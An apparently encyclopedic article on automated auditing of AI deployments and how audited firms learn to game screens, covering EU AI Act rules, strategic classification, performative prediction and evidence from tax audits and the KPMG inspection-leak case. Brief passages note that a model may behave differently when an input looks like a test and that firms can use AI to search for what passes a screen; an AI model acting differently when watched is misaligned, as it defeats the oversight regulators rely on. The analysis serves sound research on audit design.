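# Automated auditing of AI and how firms learn to pass it

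## What does it mean for AI to audit AI deployments?

Automated auditing of AI is the use of software, usually itself a form of AI, to check whether AI systems and the firms behind them obey the law. It grows out of older practices: tax offices use software to choose which returns to inspect, card companies use it to detect fraud, and financial authorities use it to check the trades and accounts that banks report to them. The financial authorities' tools are called supervisory technology, or suptech. Now that firms use AI systems for lending, customer service and trading, some writers propose using similar tools to check those systems, because regulators will not have the staff to look at each one.

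A known weakness of the older practice is that a firm can learn what a program checks for and change only that, without changing its conduct. This is called *gaming*. How far automated checking can keep up with the number of AI systems depends a good deal on how often firms game the checks and how often the prospect of a check makes them behave better instead.

A *screen* is an automated test or score that decides which firms or systems get closer examination. An *audit* is that examination, in which a regulator or an independent body determines whether a firm or system complies with a rule. A screen can raise suspicion, but a finding that could support a fine requires an audit. The firm under audit is the *auditee*. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes *providers*, which develop an AI system (or have one developed) and put it on the market under their own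 name, from *deployers*, which use an AI system in their work. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

### One case, from data to sanction

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses AI agents to sign up new clients. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The bank's agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Suppose the bank (the deployer) bought the agents from a software company (the provider), and a regulator wants to know whether the agents turn people away on illegal grounds.

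The regulator first collects data. The bank might send a quarterly report on refusals or hand over the agents' logs, or the regulator might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic origin. Software then turns the data into a score, such as the difference in refusal rates between the two sets of invented applications, and sends the file to staff if the score passes a cut-off. Staff read individual decisions and question the bank. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that somebody has to decide at this stage whether the agent made a defensible judgment call or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of lending and not just practice in sorting alerts. If the staff find a breach, the bank changes the agents' instructions, the provider retrains the model, or the regulator imposes a fine.

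The AI Act caps most fines for larger companies at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is 7.5 million euros or 1 percent. A firm that considered only the fines would have less to lose from a misleading answer than from the breach the answer hides.

Two numbers describe the screening software's accuracy. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of violators that it flags, and the *false positive rate*, f, is the share of compliant firms that it flags. If a fraction p of firms break the rule, the share of flagged firms that are violators is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

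Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 deployments break the rule, and that the screen has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 900 violating deployments and 4,950 compliant ones, so only about 15 percent of the flags are correct and staff spend most of their time on compliant deployments. Cybersecurity teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout rate of 71 percent among staff in security operations centres.

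Suppose half of the violators that the screen used to catch learn how to pass it. The detection rate drops to 45 percent, the number of flags falls from 5,850 to 5,400, and 8 percent of flags are correct. If instead nobody games the screen and half of all violators start to obey the rule, the number of flags falls to 5,425, and 8 percent are again correct. A regulator could not tell from its own flags and findings whether firms had learned to pass the screen or had started to obey the rule. It would need evidence from outside the screen, such as audits of randomly chosen firms.

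### What the software reads

The three kinds of input in the bank's case differ in how much of the evidence the auditee controls.

A report is the firm's own account, written after the event and in its own words. Much existing law relies on reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create (Article 34), take measures against them (Article 35), and pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this approach to AI. When a chatbot is built into a very large search engine, the "first point of entry" for assessing it under the AI Act is the same risk assessments, measures and audits. The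 examination therefore begins with documents that the platform wrote or paid for, although the authorities may still investigate for themselves later.

Logs are records that a system makes as it runs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, or in products such as medical devices) to record events automatically, and it requires providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A log is harder to embellish than a report, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, a bank that recorded every model call, reasoning step and use of a tool would face impractical costs, and the records would still be scattered among companies that do not share them. They advise logging selectively and watching high-stakes uses most closely. That makes sense for a budget, but it also lets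 the auditee choose which of its actions to record, unless a common format takes some of that choice away. Srikumar and Nguyen call for such a format, which would cover the model called, the tools invoked and the data accessed.

A regulator that sends test queries to an AI system can see how it responds, so it doesn't have to rely on the firm's description. But the firm still runs the system and can give the regulator a different version from the one its customers use. A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test.

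### Many systems, and systems abler than their overseers

In AI safety research, *scalable oversight* mostly means the problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors. A regulator with ten thousand lending agents to oversee has a more ordinary problem. A competent examiner could assess any one of them in a few weeks, but there are not enough examiners to assess them all.

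The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks use generative AI. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money-laundering rules. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a rise in the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

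Automation helps auditors handle volume. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers that check its models' output for policy breaches, and these once added 23 percent to the cost of running a model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut this to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share it flags. Tax offices also follow a cheap screen with a costly examination, but here software does both.

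Making audits cheaper helps much less when the overseer cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one. If a model devises a trading strategy that no examiner can follow, the regulator may ask another AI to assess it, but must then decide how far to trust that AI. How well AI auditors find faults is an empirical question. This problem partly overlaps with that of firms learning to pass audits, because a more capable system may be better at recognising a test, and a firm can use capable AI to search for whatever passes.

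### Cheaper compliance and automated regulators

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) makes the fullest case for automating both sides. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over whether to regulate AI early or leave it alone. But both predict that as AI improves, it will do more of the work of complying with rules, and do it more cheaply, so that progress in AI offsets part of the cost of regulating it.

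The cost of compliance can be considerable. An official estimate put initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law at about 55 billion dollars, and one paper puts the average firm's spending on regulatory tasks at 1.34 percent of its labour costs. An AI agent could take over much of this work. It could run safety tests on a model, try to break the model's safeguards, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and write to the regulator. It could not physically guard a data centre, replace tests that depend on human attackers, or shorten a waiting period that the law sets at a fixed number of months.

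From this they derive the *automatability trigger*, a clause under which a legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports, without authorisation, the weights (the numerical parameters) of certain dangerous models. A model falls under the bill if its training used more than 10 million dollars of computing power and if it makes a person without advanced biological training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. The bill would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists which

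- can tell whether a model falls under the bill, with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1 percent each;
- is available to all affected firms on fair terms, at no more than 10,000 dollars per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a human reviewer can easily interpret.

The figures are placeholders, and O'Keefe and Frazier leave the actual drafting to later work. Existing laws mostly limit costs by exempting smaller developers, using thresholds of computing power or money. A trigger would cap the cost for every firm and give software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. The main risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier concede, is that a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that can test for it, so the rule would not yet be in force when people need it. They also expect that it will be hard to measure in advance how much a tool will save real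 firms.

Even a tool that meets the 1 percent limits would leave much of the work to human reviewers. By the formula above, half of its flags are wrong if one tested model in a hundred falls under the bill, and about ten in eleven are wrong if one in a thousand does. The Secretary would also measure the error rates before the rule is in force, when no developer yet has a reason to defeat the tool, so a false negative rate of 1 percent at that point is weak evidence of the rate a year later. Because any firm can buy a run of the tool for 10,000 dollars, developers could also use it to practice passing. A developer that spent 10 million dollars on training could run it a hundred times for a tenth of that sum.

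O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger of manipulation when they propose rewarding firms that adopt an approved tool, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption of compliance that a regulator would have to rebut. They would deny the reward to a firm that feeds the tool misleading information, and they write that the tools should "ideally" withstand such attempts. This is the weakest point in the scheme, because a legal presumption gives firms more to gain from fooling the tool, and experience with screens in other fields gives reason to doubt that a tool can withstand a determined auditee.

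O'Keefe and Frazier hold that automated compliance works best when regulators automate too. A firm's AI could ask a regulator's AI about the rules and get an answer almost immediately, and human officials would not have to read the firm's secrets unless a dispute arose. Regulators could also draft many versions of a rule and use software to sort the responses. A simpler reason, which they do not emphasize, is that if firms can produce reports at almost no cost while officials still read at human speed, the backlog of unread reports will grow. They add that many government tasks should remain exclusively human, but do not say in detail which ones.

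### Continuous supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes relying less on fixed tests of any kind and having governments supervise the makers of the most capable AI models roughly as they supervise banks. Officials could gather information outside any formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at all levels. They could then decide how to respond, from giving private advice to delaying a product or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. To give officials this authority, the law would ban any company that does not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

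The proposal is relevant to gaming because firms can prepare for a periodic audit when they know its date and format. A supervisor who can ask for anything at any time is harder to prepare for. Supervisors could also learn what a developer does with a model before release, which no test of a public product would reveal. Wills counts this among the main benefits.

Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Supervisors may grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the state. Wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and leaves firms unsure how to comply, zealous officials may delay useful products, and hackers may target an agency that holds developers' secrets. Staffing should be added to this list. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve kept teams of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Regulators could afford to do the same for a handful of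 leading AI developers, but even 15 supervisors for each of the 95,000 or so businesses on the FCA's future list would mean 1.4 million people. The method therefore suits a few large providers but doesn't settle how to supervise the mass of deployers.

European financial regulators may bring specialist AI developers under direct supervision, because banks depend more and more on technology from outside suppliers. Officials raised the possibility in Paris on 2 December 2026, when they met to discuss the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

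### What authorities run in late 2026

Automated surveillance of markets is routine. In the United States the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees brokers, has long run algorithms over securities transaction reports, which are too numerous for human staff to read. The newer plans involve generative AI and agents, and officials mostly describe them tentatively. The FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in June in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the authority was "exploring" agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day. PYMNTS reports that the FCA's 2026/27 work programme also includes generative AI to streamline supervision, speed up authorisations and sort the information that firms send in. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*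 (2026) reported that by October the FCA was also considering agents that would help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while leaving difficult judgments to human specialists.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication. In Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*, senior officials of the EU's securities and anti-money-laundering authorities describe their ambitions to change their own working methods, and the obstacles. Regulators' use of such tools does not establish whether the tools change what banks do or only what they report.

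In all these uses, the tools examine trades, filings, messages and case files rather than query a firm's AI system. They will detect misbehaviour by a bank's AI only when it shows up in one of those records.

In the EU, much of the power to examine AI systems themselves now lies with the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including certain systems that financial institutions provide. The Office may order a firm to retain data, give access to its AI system and explain how it works. It may also inspect premises and appoint outside auditors, and it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a firm that refuses. These provisions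 neither require nor forbid the Office to use automated tools. National authorities supervise most other systems, but several member states had yet to appoint theirs as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### When Article 72 applies

Much of the data for automated audits in Europe would come from monitoring required by Article 72 of the AI Act. Under that article, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents.

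Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended text of *Article 113*. The Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also treats the delay as confined to Chapter III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date became earlier. The original Act delayed all the corresponding duties for those systems until August 2027, but the replacement clause mentions only Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to them from 2 August 2026.

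In practice, providers have little to do yet, because Article 72 applies to providers of high-risk systems and the rules that define "high-risk" have been postponed. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, is not due until 2 September 2027.

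Older systems may be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one unit was sold before the Chapter III date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that releases a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore sell it to banks for years without having to produce a monitoring plan, and it would have a reason to delay any improvement that would count as a significant change.

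## How do firms learn what a screen looks for?

A firm can game a screen only if it knows roughly what the screen measures and where the cut-off is. It can learn this from published rules, its own past audits, advisers who see many clients, former officials, or vendors that also serve its competitors, or by testing a filing in software before submitting it. AI makes nearly all of these methods easier, some more than others.

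### Published rules and past audits

One well-measured case of firms adapting to a published rule involves software used by investors rather than regulators. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published lists of words that count as negative in company reports, and the lists became a standard input for programs that score the tone of filings. Sean Cao and three co-authors report in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that US companies that expected many machine downloads of their filings began avoiding the listed words after 2011. They did not start avoiding negative words from an older Harvard dictionary, which suggests that the lists were the cause. Managers of these companies also sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, and neither change required any change in the companies' finances.

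A language model can now read a long statute or edit a report to fit any published list in minutes. Numerical thresholds are even easier to target. Italy's Sector Studies estimated a minimum income for each type of small business and helped to steer audits towards returns below it, which gave taxpayers a reason to report income just above that minimum. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) describes a simulation in which firms moved closer to the legal limit when the rule was machine-readable.

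Keeping the criteria secret helps only up to a point. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls secrecy "not a robust solution", partly because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Suppose a screen flags every score below some fixed cut-off between 0 and 1,000, and a firm always learns whether it was flagged. If the firm files a score in the middle of the remaining range each time, it can locate the cut-off to within a point in ten filings. At one filing a year that takes a decade, and real screens are harder to infer because they combine many features and rarely announce their flags. AI does little to speed this up, because the firm is limited by how often it files, not by how well it can analyse the results. AI would matter more for a deployment that an automated auditor scores every day.

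Audits change the returns people file later, but it is less clear what people learn from them. In the basic economic model of tax evasion, an audit should teach taxpayers nothing, because they already know the audit rate. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) compared self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns the tax authority audited with similar people it did not audit. Face-to-face audits that began before the person filed the next return raised reported tax by an average of 42 percent over two years. Mail audits at the same stage lowered it by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second. Perhaps people discovered how little a mail audit checks. But mail audits that began later raised reported tax by 26 percent in the first year, and Beer and colleagues say the cause of the difference is unclear.

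### Advisers, vendors and former officials

An adviser gets around the shortage of filings by pooling those of its clients. In the example of the hidden cut-off, an adviser who could spread the scores of 31 clients evenly would need two years instead of ten to find the cut-off.

*Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (2020), by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, draws on the tax records of about 4.7 million Italian sole proprietors. An audit raised the income that a person reported the next year by 7.5 percent. An audit of another client of the same accountant raised it by 1.5 percent, while audits of similar people with other accountants had no effect. Because accountants had an average of 31 clients each, the other clients' extra reported income added up to more than three times that of the audited client.

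News of an audit spreads through accountants, and in Italy it led people to report more income. It is harder to tell whether it made them honest, because a client who hears why the agency audited someone else can declare just enough to avoid an audit. Battaglini and colleagues also find that taxpayers choose accountants by how much evasion the accountant tolerates. When an accountant retires, the clients tend to move to another with a similar tolerance.

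A vendor that supplies one AI system or compliance program to many firms is in the same position as the accountant, but with far more clients. If a regulator flags one bank's lending agents, the vendor can change the product for every bank that bought it. The change could be a real correction or a trick for passing the screen, and either would spread equally fast. The Italian figures are only a rough guide to how strong this effect might be.

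Former officials can tell a firm what it would struggle to infer from its filings. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of US audit firms and keeps secret both which audits it will inspect and how it chooses them. In its 2013 inspections, it found 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest firms, to be deficient. *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) sets out allegations by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against five people over what followed. KPMG hired an official from the team that inspected it, and he brought the list of planned inspections and the selection criteria with him. The firm had also hired an outside consultant to predict the next year's selections, and two senior partners allegedly told the recruit to share everything he knew with the consultant.

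In 2016 a PCAOB employee allegedly leaked the names of 12 KPMG clients whose audits were due for inspection. KPMG staff then revised working papers for audits the firm had already reported on, and the SEC found that this brought "a substantial improvement" in that year's inspection results. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a penalty that also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

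AI makes an inspector's knowledge more useful to a firm, because anyone with a list of criteria and some past selections can now build a predictive model without hiring a consultant. It does not make it cheaper to recruit an inspector or obtain a leak.

### Rehearsing the filing

The time and effort needed for rehearsal have probably fallen the most. A firm that can run the screen itself, or a good imitation of it, does not have to wait a year for each result. The testing tool that O'Keefe and Frazier imagine would allow this.

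An experiment on US tax law suggests how rehearsal works. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) wrote out 36 known tax-avoidance schemes and broke the legal arguments for them into 193 steps. They gave the arguments to AI models and addressed every legally valid objection until OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 rated every step at least arguable, roughly the standard that can spare a taxpayer penalties. Advisers who promote such schemes often refine their arguments with a colleague in the same way. The models also passed arguments that an expert would have rejected. When the researchers substituted a step that invalidated each scheme, o3 still rated 12 of the 36 arguable, Google's Gemini 2.5 rated 14 arguable and Claude 4 rated 20.

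Each scheme took experts at least nine hours to write up and check. At the rates of more than 1,000 dollars an hour that many US tax lawyers charge, that work costs over 9,000 dollars per scheme, far more than a query to a model. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found the models generally mediocre, but an older one, o1-preview, invented a scheme that worked and appears to be new. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results understate what the models available to firms now can do. A loophole in the law differs from a blind spot in a screen, but a firm can look for either by proposing something, testing it and revising it until it passes. Tax agencies can run the same search, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope they will.

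### Who adjusts, and by how much

Hardt and colleagues describe this behaviour as a game with two moves. First, a decision maker, here the regulator, commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting firms. Each firm then sees the rule and may change its features at a known cost, which it does if acceptance is worth more than the cheapest change that would secure it. The regulator wants to judge firms by their original features, so it must anticipate these changes when choosing its rule. The study of such problems is called *strategic classification*.

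Suppose a firm needs a score of 60 to pass, passing is worth 100 to it, and each extra point costs 10. Firms that start between 50 and 60 will then raise their scores and pass along with the rest. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 70, only firms that started above 60 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the screen sorts firms correctly again. But a firm that started at 61 now has to spend 90 to pass, when it deserved to pass without spending anything. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show more generally, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, that stricter rules of this kind help the decision maker but harm those it judges.

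If AI cuts the cost of gaining a point from 10 to 2, firms up to 50 points short of the pass mark can pass, and the regulator would have to raise the mark by 50 points instead of 10.

For costs as regular as these, Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For arbitrary costs, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the best rule unless P equals NP. They also tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of which were spam. A spammer can change the length of a post freely but loses money by removing the link, so the method gives more weight to features like links. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But Hardt and colleagues simulated the gaming and chose the costs themselves, so the test is weak evidence about real spammers.

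Real companies seem to weigh the benefits of changing their tone against the drawbacks. In the published version of the word-list study, Cao's *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tone changed more among companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance. It also changed more where the drawbacks were smaller, for example because the risk of litigation was lower.

### Gaming or improvement

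Some firms raise their scores by behaving better. A bank whose AI agents are tested with paired applications can close the gap in refusals by correcting the agents or by making them recognise invented applicants, and both methods give the same score. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) makes this point generally and works out when a rule can induce people to improve instead of gaming it.

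Whether an applicant earns a qualification or fakes one depends a good deal on the risk of getting caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 worse off than one whose fake succeeds. If a check exposes a fake 5 percent of the time, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40 percent, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20 percent, where both options cost 0.6.

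The applicant cares only about the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss, so if the loss were half as large, the check would have to succeed twice as often to deter faking equally well. This is a reason to worry about the EU AI Act's lower cap on fines for misleading an authority. However, more checking is not always better, because checks sometimes accuse honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of checking is the lowest one that deters faking.

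Repeated tests also favour improvement, because a firm may have to game each test anew, whereas an improvement lasts. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), the long-run cost of improvement is its immediate cost times 1 − r, where r reflects both how much the test-taker cares about the future and how much of the improvement it retains. If r is 0.8, a well-designed series of tests may induce improvement that costs nearly five times as much as gaming, whereas a single test could induce it only if it cost less than gaming.

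In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), subjects just short of a threshold choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Those further away improve if the effort required is low enough. A regulator that sees firms' scores bunch just above its cut-off therefore has some reason to suspect manipulation, but the scores alone cannot prove it.

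The regulator also needs to know which features cause good conduct and which are only correlated with it. Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school but would stop doing so if admissions officers counted books and parents bought many that went unread. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement has to solve a causal problem of this sort.

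### Retraining the screen

Regulators can respond to adaptation by retraining a screen on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when this process stabilizes. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Examples include a prediction that firms game, a crime forecast that brings police patrols, which deter the crime, and a default prediction that leads a bank to charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

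Suppose a bank forecasts that 50 percent of a group of borrowers will default, and 70 percent do. If each point added to the forecast raises the default rate by a fifth of a point, a forecast of 70 percent leads to a default rate of 74 percent. The bank retrains its model and forecasts 74, which leads to 74.8, and the forecasts soon settle at 75. The model is then *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the population its own use has produced. If each added point raised the default rate by more than a point, every retraining would move the forecast by more than the one before.

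The general condition for retraining to settle is ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the population moves when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), and β is a limit on how quickly the slope of that function can change. Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the condition with real credit data and simulated applicants, who altered features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy enough to change. Easier gaming therefore lets more firms through and, past some point, can prevent retraining from ever settling. Even a stable screen may catch few violators, if no screen can do better once firms have responded.

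### What learning does to the workload

In the earlier example of 100,000 deployments, the screen caught 900 of the 1,000 violators, and 15.4 percent of its 5,850 flags were right. If violators adapt until the screen catches only 400 of them, it still produces 5,350 flags, of which 7.5 percent are right. Staff then review about 13 files for each violator they find, up from six or seven.

This calculation assumes that compliant firms, which receive most of the flags, do not adapt. They may well adapt, since an audit is a nuisance for them too. If they learn to avoid flags as successfully as the violators do, the false positive rate falls from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. The screen then produces 2,600 flags, of which 400 are correct, so its success rate is again 15.4 percent. A regulator that tracked only its workload and success rate would see the workload fall by more than half and the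 success rate stay the same, while six times as many violators got through.

### Where the assumptions fail

The basic theory of strategic classification assumes that each firm knows the exact rule and what every change would cost. Many firms know less than that. KPMG, for example, hired a consultant to predict inspections because it did not know the PCAOB's criteria. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most Americans who had been audited by mail said they had never been audited. Where firms know this little, a screen will keep working longer than the theory predicts. AI weakens that protection because a small firm can now afford analysis that once required a large firm's budget.

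A regulator also has to estimate what it costs firms to change their scores, and the estimate goes out of date as AI tools get cheaper. A large provider can spread the cost of gaming the screen over thousands of deployments, so a pass mark that deters an ordinary firm from gaming may not deter the provider. Raising the mark for everyone would burden small firms that already comply.

The results on retraining assume data on the whole population, including true outcomes. But a regulator knows the true outcomes only for firms it has audited, a problem known as *selective labels*, so its new data will contain few of the violators that the old screen missed.

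Much of the theory assumes that firms have no memory and no plans. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes both strategic classification and performative prediction as essentially one-shot. That is fair to the basic models, though a little unfair to work such as *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the screen changes from round to round, but the population responds only to the current version. Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring throughout a system's life, and over that time a firm can also choose when to misreport, for instance by reporting honestly only in the rounds it expects somebody to check.

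## How do taxpayers respond to computer-selected audits?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a formula to pick tax returns for audit since 1969, so American taxpayers have had more than half a century to adapt to it. But the formula is secret, so it is hard for outsiders to measure how well taxpayers have adapted. Better evidence comes from other countries, and much of it concerns enforcement that taxpayers could anticipate.

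### How the IRS scores a return

The IRS calls its formula the discriminant index function, or DIF. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, describes it as a statistical model that scores each return for audit potential. Staff receive the returns in descending order of score.

The lines of the return that count, and their weights, are secret, but the general method is standard. Discriminant analysis starts from two groups of audited returns, those that auditors corrected and those they left alone, and measures which group a new return resembles more. Suppose deductions average 50 percent of income among the corrected returns and 30 percent among the others, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, the score of a return with deductions at x percent of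 income is

(50 − 30) / 10² × (x − 40) = 0.2(x − 40).

A return at 50 percent scores 2. The score is a natural logarithm, so such a return is about 7.4 (e²) times as common among the corrected returns as among the others. If one return in ten needs correction overall, this one has about a 45 percent chance of needing it. With many lines, the method gives each line a weight and adds up the results.

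A taxpayer who has invented deductions can lower this score by inventing fewer. With deductions at 45 percent of income, the score drops to 1, but the taxpayer also pays tax on the amount no longer deducted. Some apparent gaming of a tax screen is therefore partial compliance that brings in revenue. Moving the invented amount to a line that carries less weight also lowers the score and costs the taxpayer less.

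The IRS uses the DIF to select only some of the people it audits. In the division for small businesses and the self-employed, audits selected this way made up about 29 percent of the field audits closed in fiscal 2023.

Once the DIF has picked an individual return, a machine-learning model now chooses which items on it to question. Employees used to do this by hand, and different employees reached different results on the same returns. The model predicts each line of a return from the other lines and passes the three most suspicious items to the auditor, who may ignore them. The IRS estimates that the change freed 14 employees for audits that could bring in about $26 million a year.

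Unlike the DIF, this model trains on the current year's returns and not on audit results. It therefore detects unusual returns, which are not necessarily wrong. If a popular tax preparer put the same false claim on enough returns, the claim would start to look normal.

### Random audits as training data

The DIF depends on the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits a statistically representative sample of taxpayers. The sample includes low-scoring returns that the formula would never pick, some of them filed by people who have learned to keep their scores low.

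Even in random audits, auditors miss some underreporting. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2024 that the IRS uses a statistical correction for this, which raises its estimate of the tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from 145 billion dollars to 278 billion. The IRS had not analysed why the gap is so large. Evasion that auditors regularly miss enters the training data as compliance, so a screening formula fitted to those data will tend to pass it.

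The IRS is also piloting AI to choose the research sample. The sample can still be valid if the agency knows each return's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

A shortage of auditors can leave the models with too little data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to IRS officials, staff cuts will mean fewer audits and so fewer known outcomes, perhaps too few to retrain models when a new tax law changes how people behave.

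### The secrecy of the formula

Under section 6103 of the US tax code, the IRS need not disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after Susan and Philip Long, two researchers who had sued for data from the random audits, won a favourable ruling from a federal appeals court. The usual justification, given in PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, is that publishing the criteria would show evaders how to avoid selection. The secrecy extends to newer tools. GAO found that 65 of the 126 AI uses the IRS listed in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or research exempt from it.

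The statistician Amir Aczel tried to work out the I.R.S.'s formula for selecting audits by analysing returns the agency had audited. In *How to Beat the I.R.S. at Its Own Game* (1995), he advised readers to keep certain ratios of deductions to income below the levels that seemed to attract audits. His approach resembles a firm's search for a hidden cut-off through repeated filings, except that he used many people's returns.

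There are good reasons to doubt that he found the DIF itself. If the mix of audits then resembled that of 2023, many people in such a sample were audited for reasons unrelated to their score. High deductions also correlate with other features that the formula may weigh instead. The IRS does not publish the formula, so no reader could check the answer. Readers who followed the advice by claiming smaller deductions would have paid more tax.

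### What official reviews found

It is still unclear whether the IRS's newer models are better than its older methods at selecting returns to audit. In 2025 TIGTA found that the agency had no adequate process for checking this once a model was in use. The IRS had tested models before launch, but "better" is hard to define. In one test, a trial model for selecting individual returns brought in more tax per hour of audit work, but more of its audits found nothing to correct. At the time of the review, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

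The best-documented case involves large partnerships, which pass their profits to partners that may also be partnerships. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that an AI model analysed 282,884 returns for tax year 2021 from partnerships with assets above $10 million and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. The IRS narrowed these to 150 across a range of industries, chose 78 to audit, and added related partnerships, for a total of 82. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of the audits, 33 of them with no changes.

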